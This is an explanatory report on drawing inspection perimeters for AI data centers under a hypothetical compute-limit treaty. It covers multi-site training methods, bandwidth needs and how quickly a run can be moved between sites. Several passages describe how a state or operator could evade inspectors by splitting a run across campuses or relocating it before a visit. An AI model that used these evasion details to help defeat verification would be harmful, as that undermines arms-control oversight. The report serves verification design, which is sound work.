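# Defining an inspection perimeter for distributed and networked AI compute

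## What a site boundary does in an AI inspection

An inspection perimeter is the agreed boundary that determines which areas inspectors may enter and where they monitor movement in and out. States have long drawn such boundaries around missile factories and nuclear plants, and several research groups now propose similar inspections for the data centers that train AI. No known agreement provides for these inspections yet.

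Suppose an international agreement capped the amount of computing anyone may put into a single AI model. One country suspects another of breaking the cap, and its inspectors get permission to enter one building, which they find full of busy processors. The suspected computation is running on three campuses hundreds of kilometers apart, and this building holds only a small part of it. The inspectors can count everything in the building and find that it falls well below the cap, but still learn very little about the suspected model.

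### Chips, runs and buildings

The processors in that building are AI chips, such as GPUs and TPUs, built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training begins with weights that give useless output. The chips work through a large body of data in batches, and for each batch they measure the error in the output and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. A training run is the whole computation that produces one model or trains an existing model further. In a big run, thousands of chips split the work and must keep exchanging results so that they all train the same model.

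Hardware fails often at this scale, so engineers periodically save the state of the run as a checkpoint. Training can resume from a checkpoint on the same chips or on different ones, which is important for inspections.

A data-center building houses the chips with their power and cooling. A campus is a group of such buildings on one piece of land under one operator. A cloud region is a set of data centers in one area that a cloud company sells to customers as one place to run work. Operators can also join distant campuses by fast networks so that they share a workload, as Microsoft has done with campuses in different US states. A fenced site, a cloud region and a training run may therefore each cover a different set of buildings.

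In a challenge inspection, one party accuses another of a violation and names a place to be inspected at short notice. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, draw on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties and note that formal challenge inspections tend to go unused when a great power backs the violator. They would like a future AI treaty to let anomalies in computing data trigger an inspection automatically, so that no party has to make an accusation. Inspectors would still need to trace an odd pattern in power-grid or cloud data to a specific place, and a run on three campuses has many places to inspect.

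### What the boundary is for

A perimeter limits what the inspected party must open to inspectors. Data centers hold model weights, customers' data and sometimes military work, so few governments would sign an agreement that let foreign inspectors go wherever they liked. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, because the openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure. The report treats this tradeoff as the central political challenge for some kinds of AI agreement.

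The boundary also defines what the inspection covers. Inspectors can check the claim that building 4 holds 10,000 chips because both sides know where building 4 ends. Without a boundary, inspectors could not tell whether they had counted every chip.

The boundary's remaining function is to let inspectors see what leaves the site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years. They checked every departing truck for banned missiles, because any finished missile had to leave through the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

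A site boundary is useful when the thing being inspected is slow to move. A government can limit inspectors to one building, and its rival can accept that limit, if the evidence will still be there when the inspectors arrive. Their count is useful if it is still accurate the next day. Guards at the gate can catch things that have to pass through it in a form they recognize.

AI chips fit the assumption fairly well. They sit in heavy racks with their own power and cooling, and moving thousands of them requires workers, trucks and another building with enough electricity. Scher and Thiergart (2024) base their simplest proposal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* on this. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and set up security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. Harack and colleagues argue more generally that computing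 hardware is easier to control than data and algorithms because it is physical.

A site boundary does not confine a computation. A run can leave a building as a checkpoint sent over a fiber-optic cable that also carries ordinary business traffic, and copying the checkpoint removes nothing from the building. An operator can stop the run in building 4 and resume it elsewhere while the inspectors are still traveling. When they arrive and count the chips, none will be missing. Network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the data on a cable, might let inspectors observe this transfer too, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring at a data center's link to the outside world. In the case of the three campuses, however, nobody had to move anything because most of the run was outside the perimeter from the start.

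Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of GPUs can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Because chips aren't illegal in themselves, counting them matters less than it otherwise would. Under most rules that researchers discuss, inspectors also need to know what workloads the chips have been running, and workloads can move quickly.

### What is in force in December 2026

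As of early December 2026, no known agreement between states gives inspectors a right to enter an AI data center. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have agreed only to more limited measures that do not need an inspection perimeter. In September they decided to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

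The closest thing to a call for inspections came on September 22, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. Such a body would have little to inspect without the United States and China.

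The US government, by contrast, currently opposes international oversight of AI. Trump rejected international regulation of AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly that month (Digital Journal, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). A White House official had already said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use his country's G20 presidency in 2027 for a proposed "Manchester Compact" with incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

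Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have promised the White House that they will hire external safety auditors by December 31. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors may learn a lot about the companies' models, but the pledges give no foreign government a right to inspect, so they do not address where an international inspection would stop.

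### What inspectors would be checking

An inspector's simplest task is counting chips. Inspectors could also examine chips for tampering and audit a site's security, according to *Summary*, a plain-language account from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart work. Scher and Thiergart also describe a remote alternative in which chips prove roughly where they are by answering servers around the world, with the delay of each answer indicating distance. The method's weak point is the secret key each chip uses to sign its answers, because anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location.

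*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two tasks. To verify declared uses of computing, inspectors must confirm that the models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. To detect undeclared uses, they must check that all activity at known data centers is accounted for, and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips.

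A perimeter around a known site helps with accounting at that site but not with hidden sites. This may be why three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues recommend rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. An engineer who worked on a secret run knows about it regardless of which building it used. The other three layers are security features inside chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues think these technical layers can probably be circumvented until substantial further research is done and infrastructure is built.

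Then there are limits on computing itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines a compute threshold as the quantity above which a violation becomes possible. An agreement can state it as a total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) or as a speed (operations per second, FLOP/s). For a training run the total is roughly

operations = chips × peak speed per chip × fraction of peak achieved × seconds.

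The site boundary can determine whether inspectors find a breach. Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of it, the run lasts 90 days, and the limit is 2 × 10^26 operations. A building with 10,000 chips performs about 3 × 10^25 operations, and a campus with 40,000 chips performs about 1.2 × 10^26, so both are under the limit. Three such campuses working on one model perform about 3.7 × 10^26 operations, nearly double the limit, but inspectors who assessed each site separately could visit every building on every campus without finding a breach.

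Inspectors have to know which chips to add together even for a limit on speed, which looks easier to check because they can calculate the speed from a chip count and a data sheet.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting that has the same problem. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, and a verifier tests the registry, for example by re-running some of the work in a data center that both sides trust. The operator then tries to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. With the numbers above, a violation takes about 139 million chip-hours, and one campus has only 86 million in 90 days, so a campus assessed alone could leave every hour unexplained and still be cleared. The three campuses together have 259 million, and a forbidden run would need only a little over half of them. To rule out a violation, the accounts have to cover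 all the sites that could have worked together.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, though it is labor-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. The same survey cites a four-level scheme for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues, whose top level combines short-notice inspections with hardware tests and continuous monitoring against active deception. They consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Harack and colleagues find that many AI agreements, such as those that pool resources for a shared goal, are already verifiable, but that rules on what data centers compute are not. They think such rules could become verifiable with about five years of serious effort, using new verification hardware in data centers and a jointly verified facility for confidential checks.

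### How far the reports get with split training

All three of the main verification reports take training across several sites seriously. Harack and colleagues assume that it works with minimal loss of efficiency, which is one of four deliberately pessimistic assumptions in their report. They conclude from this assumption that governance must reach small data centers as well as large ones.

Scher and Thiergart think developers will probably keep large runs in a few big data centers if nothing restricts those runs. Under a ban, a state that wanted to cheat would have reason to hide a run by spreading it over many sites, perhaps with about 5,000 chips each. MIRI likewise says that watching the large data centers encourages cheaters to use many smaller ones. If many sites can act as one, a list of buildings is a poor guide to what a state can train. This is one of the reasons Scher and Thiergart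 give for tracking chips and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centers. They would still monitor both, but expect chips to be more reliable to track.

Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips for several months, and want to leave smaller activities alone. Small sites are not automatically exempt, because the limit applies to the use rather than the building, and the list of things to rule out includes decentralized collections of chips. A site with a few hundred chips can matter if it works with enough others, and an inspector looking only at that site would have trouble telling whether it does.

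The summaries of Scher and Thiergart and of Baker and colleagues thus both add to the places that need watching. Neither summary settles whether an inspector who finds part of a run in one building is allowed to follow it into the next. The answer depends partly on how closely the computers in the buildings have to work together.

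## How one training run uses several data centers

Several data centers can share a training run if the links between them deliver data before the chips run out of work. The amount of data depends on how engineers divide the run. For a very large model, one common method needs a dedicated fiber-optic connection carrying more than a terabit per second, while others need a hundredth of that or less.

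In each step of training, the chips process one batch and calculate how a change in each weight would affect the error. The result is the gradient, a list with one number per weight. Engineers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, which is another name for weights.

Chips in the same rack often share the work of a single layer, one of the successive stages of the model's calculation. This method, tensor parallelism, requires the chips to exchange partial results at every layer. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) rules it out between data centers because the exchanges are too frequent and too large. The paper identifies two standard methods that can span sites: data parallelism and pipeline parallelism.

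### Copies that exchange gradients at every step

In data parallelism, each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. With two sites, the chips at each site calculate gradients for their share and sum them, and then the sites exchange totals. Both sites average the two totals and apply the same update, so the copies are identical when the next step starts.

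Take a model with 1 trillion parameters and gradients stored as 2-byte numbers. The gradient comes to 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, and each site has to send that much in every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the link needs

16 Tbit ÷ 10 s = 1.6 Tbit/s in each direction.

This assumes that the link is busy for the whole step. Engineers can partly achieve this by sending the gradient for some layers while the chips still work on others. If the transfer began only after the chips had finished, a 1.6 Tbit/s link would leave them idle for 10 seconds after every 10 seconds of work.

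Each site adds up its gradients before sending them, so the traffic depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on the number of chips. A campus with 100,000 chips sends the same 16 terabits per step as one with 10,000. The whole link in the example needs only as much capacity as two connections between GPUs within a site. Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, which describes the company's newest AI campuses, gives the speed of each such connection as 800 Gbit/s.

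Links between rented cloud machines are far slower. Chen and colleagues cite measurements of 1.4 to 5 Gbit/s between cloud regions. At 5 Gbit/s a single exchange would take 53 minutes, although an operator could run many connections in parallel.

Distance adds a delay that extra bandwidth cannot remove. Light needs about 5 nanoseconds per meter of fiber, the figure Chen and colleagues use. For 700 miles, roughly the distance between Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses, this gives

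1,127,000 m × 5 ns/m ≈ 5.6 ms one way, or about 11 ms for a round trip.

Cables rarely follow a straight line, so the real delay is somewhat longer. The delay hardly matters for a gradient exchange that happens once every 10 seconds, but it would severely slow tensor parallelism. For a model with 100 layers and one exchange per layer in both the forward and backward passes, it would add 1.1 seconds of waiting for each small slice of a batch, and a step contains many slices.

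Small models have shorter training steps, so the network slows them down more easily. In *Taming Latency and Bandwidth* (2025), Lu, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on four GPUs that exchanged full gradients. Over a 1 Gbit/s link with a 100-millisecond delay, training ran at about 35% of the speed the GPUs could reach. Over a 100 Mbit/s link with a 500-millisecond delay, it ran at about 15%.

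### Layers at different sites

Pipeline parallelism places different layers of a model at different sites. Site A might hold the first half and site B the second. Engineers split the batch into smaller pieces called microbatches. Site A runs a microbatch through its layers and sends the intermediate results to site B, which completes the calculation and measures the error. Site B then works backward through its layers and returns what site A needs to calculate its share of the gradient. Meanwhile, site A can start on other microbatches.

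The traffic depends on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes and on its width, the number of values each layer passes to the next per token. Suppose the batch in the trillion-parameter example has 16 million tokens and the model passes on 16,384 two-byte values per token, the width of Meta's Llama 3 405B. The sites then send each other about 4.2 terabits per step, or 0.42 Tbit/s in each direction. That is about a quarter of what data parallelism needs, but the advantage shrinks as the batch grows. Chen and colleagues conclude that pipeline parallelism is generally the better choice between data centers. Its advantage is larger for mixture-of-experts models, which have many parameters relative to their width.

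The main drawback is idle time. In a standard schedule, site A must wait for site B's result on one microbatch before starting a later one, so the delay recurs throughout the step. Chen and colleagues wrote scheduling software that reorders the work, cutting training time by up to 33.6% compared with traditional schedules using the same memory. *GeoPipe* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lets site A start more microbatches while it waits, which takes more memory because the chips must keep each microbatch's intermediate results until site B's result arrives.

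### Copies that merge every H steps

Researchers at Google developed a method called DiLoCo that drops the exchange at every step. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for H steps without contacting the others. It then calculates how far each weight has moved since the last merge, and the sites average these movements:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

M is the number of sites, θ_start the weights they all started from, and θ_m the weights at site m after H steps. A second update rule, the outer optimizer, uses Δ in place of a gradient to update the shared model. Every site then copies the updated model and starts another H steps.

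If the two sites in the example merge every 100 steps, they exchange 16 terabits every 1,000 seconds, an average of 16 Gbit/s. The original method sends all the data at once, so with a 16 Gbit/s link the chips would wait 1,000 seconds after every 1,000 seconds of work. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues, so the link needs little more capacity than the 16 Gbit/s average.

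Compression reduces the traffic further. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, shortened each number from 16 bits to 4, and the model's error rose by 0.09%, compared with 32% at 2 bits. Four-bit numbers would reduce the example's traffic to 4 Gbit/s. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers and carried the rest over to later rounds. With their settings, including a merge every 30 steps, the example would need about 0.7 Gbit/s. This is an extrapolation, since their model was about one-fourteenth the size of the one in the example.

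Douillard and colleagues also let sites train without waiting for one another. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the merged fragments. The program runs on ordinary processors, so the computer coordinating the run needs no AI chips. For a 5-billion-parameter model, they report that their method needs roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth of data parallelism. The model performed nearly as well, averaging 69.8 on a set of text tests, against 70.1 with data parallelism.

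The same team also added sites for only part of a run, to simulate spare chips becoming available at night. Going from four groups of chips to sixteen during those periods cut training time by 38%. A data center could therefore contribute to a run for a few hours a day and serve ordinary customers the rest of the time, which would make its role harder to detect in a single visit.

According to Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, frequent merging makes fast sites wait for slow ones, while infrequent merging lets the copies drift apart. Lidin and colleagues say that merging only every 100 steps, as in the example, somewhat reduces performance.

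Slow links can delay training even when GPUs synchronize infrequently. In *GeoMesh*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) used DiLoCo to train a model of 150 million parameters on four GPUs, limiting the links to 580–940 Mbit/s to imitate connections between continents. The GPUs merged their updates only every 50 steps but still spent 65.8% of their time synchronizing. Shin and colleagues then cut the traffic almost 32-fold by sending little more than the direction in which each weight had moved.

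### Practice attempts from other sites

After pretraining, the long first phase of training on large amounts of text, developers usually train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, such as math problems or programming assignments. A program scores the attempts, and the training chips adjust the model's weights to make successful behavior more likely. Generating the attempts only requires running the model, so other data centers can do it with a recent copy of the weights.

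Far more data goes to the generating sites than comes back. In the trillion-parameter example, a fresh copy of the weights is again 16 terabits, so sending one to a generating site every half hour takes about 9 Gbit/s. If the site returns a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each in that time, at 4 bytes per token, the return traffic is below 0.2 Gbit/s. The generating sites do not have to exchange data with one another, and a delay of a few minutes only means that some attempts come from a slightly older version of the model.

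*Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, an article in the trade publication Data Center Frontier, describes Microsoft's campuses as suited to splitting training work between sites. According to the article, pretraining typically stays at one site, while reinforcement learning can move to another and sites with spare capacity can generate training data. The article gives no measurements of how well this works.

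### Campuses joined by dedicated fiber

Microsoft has made the most prominent announcement. Its Atlanta campus began operating in October 2025 and is linked to its Wisconsin campus by a dedicated fiber network, for which the company says it has deployed 120,000 miles of fiber. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the sites as parts of one "AI superfactory", with hundreds of thousands of GPUs, that can work on the same training job. Microsoft has not disclosed the bandwidth between the two campuses, named a model trained across both, or said how much the distance reduces efficiency. The announcement is good evidence that Microsoft has built linked sites for training, but it does not show that a pretraining run has used both.

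Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes data-parallel training on several groups of 8,960 TPU chips each, spread across multiple data centers, with every group taking part in each training step. Google had already described multi-site training in 2023, for the largest of the first Gemini models. Neither report gives the distances between sites or the link speeds. Meta has described joining several data-center buildings in one region into a single cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs. Such a cluster avoids the problem of linking distant sites, but an inspection limited to one building would still miss the rest of it.

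Lu and colleagues mention a longer-distance test in China, where a project called DeepLink connected data centers in two cities more than 1,500 km apart to train a model with over 100 billion parameters. At that distance, a round trip through fiber takes at least 15 milliseconds. Lu and colleagues chose the slow-link setting for their GPT-2 experiment to resemble DeepLink's, but their 35% figure comes from four GPUs, so it is weak evidence of DeepLink's own efficiency.

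The GeoPipe test was much smaller but better measured. Dai and colleagues spread 64 Huawei Ascend chips over three data centers, joined by 120 km links totaling 3.2 Tbit/s, twice what the trillion-parameter example needs. They trained models of 13 and 72 billion parameters with pipeline parallelism. Their schedule cut the share of time that chips sat idle by up to 78.91%, but made each training step only about 9.1% faster.

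### Runs over the ordinary internet

Other groups train models on chips that belong to many different owners and are connected only by the internet. An early example was INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on up to 112 H100 GPUs in five countries on three continents. It used DiLoCo and merged the copies of the model every 100 steps. Each round took about 38 minutes of computing and 8.3 minutes of synchronizing, so the GPUs were computing 82.1% of the time.

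Covenant-72B is seven times larger. When Lidin and colleagues published it in March 2026, it was the largest run of this kind in both model size and amount of computation. Anyone could join or leave, and at least 70 participants took part during the run. Up to 20 contributed at a time, typically with eight B200 GPUs each. They computed for 20 minutes per round and synchronized for about 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing. Each participant uploaded its changes to a commercial cloud storage service, and the others downloaded them from there, so participants did not connect to one another directly.

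The link speeds that Lidin and colleagues report, 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads, look too low for this result. With their compression settings, each participant uploads about 16 gigabits per round, which takes more than two minutes at 110 Mbit/s. The numbers roughly fit if the speeds are in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster. Even then, a participant would need only about 4 Gbit/s.

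Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally in 2023 on nearly twice as much text. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Covenant-72B scored 67.1% and Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%. But completing a distributed run does not guarantee a useful model. Lidin and colleagues also tested a version of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from another internet-wide project, and it scored 24.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

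Pipeline parallelism can work over the internet too. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (*Agora*, 2026) trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. They divided its 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages and compressed the traffic between stages about a hundredfold. Each contributed machine held only one stage, so inspecting one would not reveal a complete model. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For the same amount of computing power, the system processed 63% as much text as a conventional cluster of H100 GPUs.

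There may also have been a larger test of Google's method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports secondhand that a 12-billion-parameter model was trained with Decoupled DiLoCo across four US regions at 2–5 Gbit/s and matched the quality of training in one data center.

| Run | Sites | Chips | Link between sites | Parameters | Evidence on efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's linked campuses | Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs | Dedicated fiber, speed unpublished | Unpublished | Announcement only |
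| Gemini 2.5 | Multiple data centers | Groups of 8,960 TPUs | Speed unpublished | Unpublished | No figure for the cost of distance |
| DeepLink | Two Chinese cities, over 1,500 km | No figure | No figure | Over 100 billion | Secondhand report, no figure |
| GeoPipe | Three data centers, 120 km links | 64 Ascend chips | 3.2 Tbit/s in total | Up to 72 billion | Steps up to 9.1% faster than with a standard schedule |
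| INTELLECT-1 | Five countries | Up to 112 H100s | Internet | 10 billion | Computing 82.1% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 participants at a time | Typically 8 B200s each | Internet | 72 billion | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 contributed machines | Mostly consumer GPUs | Internet | 8.6 billion | 63% of a conventional cluster |

The internet-wide runs are still small compared with the computing limits that researchers discuss for agreements. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in a training run as 6 × parameters × tokens. For Covenant-72B, which was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, this gives about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/400 of the 2 × 10^26 limit in the earlier example of three campuses. The runs show that the methods work with real participants and networks, but not how much quality a trillion-parameter model would lose if trained this way.

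### Whether one campus will be enough

Multi-site pretraining would matter less if single campuses became large enough for any run. Scher and Thiergart expect unrestricted developers to keep large runs in a few big data centers, and a rough calculation supports this. Microsoft's racks hold 72 GPUs and draw about 140 kilowatts, so a gigawatt of rack power supplies about 514,000 GPUs. At the speed assumed in the three-campus example, those GPUs would reach 2 × 10^26 operations in about eleven days. A developer with such a campus would have little reason to take on the extra engineering needed to split a run of that size.

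Microsoft executives say that limited land and power already make it necessary to spread training over several places. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, said that training will need more than one or two data centers. He added that no other company had run into the problem yet, because none had reached Microsoft's scale. Microsoft has an interest in promoting its network, and it also plans campuses of several gigawatts.

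The forecast seems plausible for ordinary pretraining over the next few years, as long as campuses grow about as fast as the largest runs. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, where generating attempts at other sites loses little efficiency and makes use of older campuses. The forecast also assumes that developers choose sites for efficiency. Under an agreement that limits computing per site, or that sends inspectors only to the largest campuses, a developer trying to evade the rule might accept a 10% or even a 40% loss of efficiency. The people drawing a perimeter should therefore plan for split runs even if most companies stop using them.

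### Which runs need a dedicated link

A very large model whose copies exchange full gradients at every step needs a dedicated link of around a terabit per second or more. A very large pipeline-parallel run without heavy compression needs a dedicated link of hundreds of gigabits per second. These links require fiber and equipment that an operator has to install or lease, so inspectors have a physical reason to treat the connected campuses as one site.

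Runs that merge every few dozen steps don't need a dedicated link, and neither do sites that only generate attempts for reinforcement learning. By the estimates above, even a trillion-parameter model would need between 0.7 and 16 Gbit/s, which a large data center can carry alongside its other traffic. Any rule that uses bandwidth to decide which sites belong together has to account for this, because a dedicated link shows that two campuses could be working closely together, but the lack of one doesn't show that a building is working alone.

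## How fast a training run can be moved between data centers

An operator with free chips at another site and a fast link to it can probably move a trillion-parameter training run in about 20 minutes. Over a slow link, copying the run's saved state can take more than a day. These times determine whether the operator can move a run before inspectors arrive.

Operators move and restart jobs for ordinary reasons. Machines fail, urgent jobs push out less urgent ones, and one site may have spare chips while another has a queue. Microsoft's Atlanta campus relies on a dependable grid connection and has no backup generators for its GPUs, so a long power cut would stop a run until it could restart from a checkpoint.

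To move a run, the operator saves a checkpoint, copies it to the new site and makes sure the training data is available there. The operator also frees enough chips at the new site, starts the program on them and gets the run back to its former speed. Some of these steps can overlap. For example, the operator can free the chips while the checkpoint is being copied.

### Saving a checkpoint

A checkpoint is several times larger than the finished model. In a typical setup, the chips keep a 2-byte copy of each parameter for fast arithmetic, a more precise 4-byte copy, and two 4-byte running averages based on past gradients. This adds up to 14 bytes per parameter, so a run with 1 trillion parameters has a 14-terabyte checkpoint. The 2-byte copies account for only 2 terabytes of that.

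Most published figures are close to this. *GoCkpt* (2025) gives 16 gigabytes for a model with a billion parameters. *Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) lists a 24.2-gigabyte checkpoint for a model with 1.8 billion parameters, or about 13 bytes per parameter. It also lists a 274-gigabyte checkpoint for an internal Microsoft model with 8 billion parameters, or 34 bytes per parameter, so some runs may take more than twice as long to copy as the estimates below.

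Saving is fast because the machines in a run can all save their shares of the state at once. By *GoCkpt*'s figures, copying 16 gigabytes from a GPU to its host computer takes a little over a second over an older type of connection. If the 14-terabyte state were split evenly across 1,000 chips, each would hold 14 gigabytes, and they could all copy their shares in about a second.

Writing the data to storage takes longer. *TierCheck* (2026) compares several checkpointing systems on 40-billion-parameter models, and the existing systems took 11.5 to 20 seconds per checkpoint. Training can continue for part of that time. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes a system that writes checkpoints while the GPUs keep working, and test runs with frequent checkpoints finished 1.3 to 5.7 times faster than with other tools. With systems like these, a large run usually has a recent checkpoint ready to copy.

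### Copying the checkpoint

The 14-terabyte state is 112 terabits, so the copying time is

time = 112 Tbit ÷ link speed.

| Link speed | For comparison | Copying time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Tbit/s | About six times the dedicated link in the gradient-exchange example | 11 seconds |
| 1.6 Tbit/s | The dedicated link in that example | 70 seconds |
| 400 Gbit/s | Half the speed of one GPU's network connection at Microsoft's newest campuses | 5 minutes |
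| 25 Gbit/s | Somewhat more than an uncompressed run needs if its sites merge every 100 steps | 75 minutes |
| 5 Gbit/s | The fastest of the measured connections between rented machines in different cloud regions | 6 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | A fast household connection | 31 hours |

These times assume that the link carries nothing else and that storage at both ends can read and write as fast as the link transfers data. If two campuses have a link fast enough to train together by exchanging full gradients, they can therefore also move a whole run from one to the other in about a minute.

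If the new site already has an older checkpoint, for instance as a backup, the operator needs to send only the changes since then. *LayerCheck* (2026) applies this idea to post-training, the phase after pretraining. It saves a layer of the model only when the layer has changed significantly, which reduced the total volume of checkpoints by a factor of up to 22.6. After a restart, the model's error differed by at most 0.54% from that of an uninterrupted run. The first copy still has to include every layer, so the method mostly helps an operator that has already been sending checkpoints to the new site.

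A run that already spans several sites may need no copying. If each site holds a complete copy of the model and one site drops out, the others can continue with fewer chips. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes multi-building runs at Meta that instead split the parameters across the chips in all the buildings. Each building then holds only part of the model, so the run can't simply continue without it. Li and colleagues also discuss keeping a full copy in each building to reduce traffic between them.

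### Getting the training data in place

For many of Meta's jobs, the training data is harder to move than the checkpoint. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang et al., 2024) describes the company's scheduler, which assigns training jobs to tens of cloud regions. It runs a job only in a region that already has the job's data, because GPUs are too expensive to leave idle while data arrives from far away. Copying a dataset between regions took a median of 2.1 hours, and 1% of copies took more than 4.9 hours.

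Cable speed probably has little effect on these times. The median copy was 565 megabytes, which a 1 Gbit/s link could carry in about five seconds. Meta treats the copies as background traffic and allocates bandwidth by deadline, so an urgent copy could be much faster. Meta also avoids most of the waiting by copying popular data in advance. Usually fewer than 0.1% of jobs have to wait for data, although the extra copies roughly double the storage Meta needs.

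A language model trained on text needs much less. The trillion-parameter example in the previous section processes 16 million tokens every 10 seconds. At 4 bytes per token, that is

16,000,000 × 4 bytes ÷ 10 s = 6.4 MB/s, or about 51 Mbit/s.

The new site could start training right away and receive the text during the run. Even a complete dataset of 10 trillion tokens would be 40 terabytes, about three times the size of the checkpoint. Images and video take up far more space, so the operator might have to copy them well before the run.

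### Restarting

The new site has to load the training software on every machine, connect the chips to one another and read in the checkpoint. Choudhury and colleagues report a median of 150 seconds for obtaining and setting up a job's containers, which package a program with the software it depends on. One job in a hundred took more than 449 seconds, and the largest language-model jobs could take 10 minutes or longer.

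*BootSeer* (2025) analyzes the startup of large training jobs. In one industrial job, setting up the model took 41 seconds, including 6.7 seconds to initialize the software that GPUs use to communicate. Loading the checkpoint and the data can take longer than everything else. In big jobs, thousands of machines also request the same software at once and overload the server that supplies it.

After a hardware failure, the run must also repeat the steps since its last checkpoint. In *TierCheck*'s measurements of one existing system, loading the checkpoint took 16 seconds and repeating the lost steps took about 20 seconds. In a planned move, the operator can avoid repeating steps by stopping the run right after saving a checkpoint.

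The run may still be slow at first if the new site has a different network, because the best way to divide the model among the chips (its layout) depends on the network. In tests and simulations of training across several buildings, Li and colleagues' software found layouts up to 64.62% faster than Meta's production setup. That is a best case, but it suggests a run could lose a good deal of speed by keeping its old layout after a move. Automatic tools should greatly reduce the engineering time needed to find a better layout.

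At 400 Gbit/s, copying the trillion-parameter run takes 5 minutes and starting the job takes perhaps 10 to 15, so training resumes after roughly 15 to 20 minutes. At 25 Gbit/s, the total is about an hour and a half. On links slower than about 190 Gbit/s, copying takes more than 10 minutes and is usually the slowest stage, provided that the chips are available.

### Moves at Microsoft and Meta

By 2022, Microsoft had a scheduler called Singularity that could move jobs automatically. Shukla and colleagues describe how it can stop a training job and resume it on other machines, including machines in another region, without any changes to the user's code. It first waits until every part of the job has reached the same point and no messages are in transit. Then it saves the contents of the GPUs' memory and the state of the running program, uploads both to cloud storage and downloads them at the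 destination, so the job resumes exactly where it stopped.

In tests with seven models, complete moves took between 28 and 141 seconds. The 8-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs took the longest, and uploading and downloading accounted for 98 of its 141 seconds. Singularity could also restart that job on half as many GPUs, which took 228 seconds. Each GPU then alternated between the work of two, so training continued at about half speed.

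The tests are good evidence that the method works, but they used at most 32 GPUs, and the largest model was 1/125 the size of the one in the example. A much larger job would have more data to transfer and more machines that could fail during the restart.

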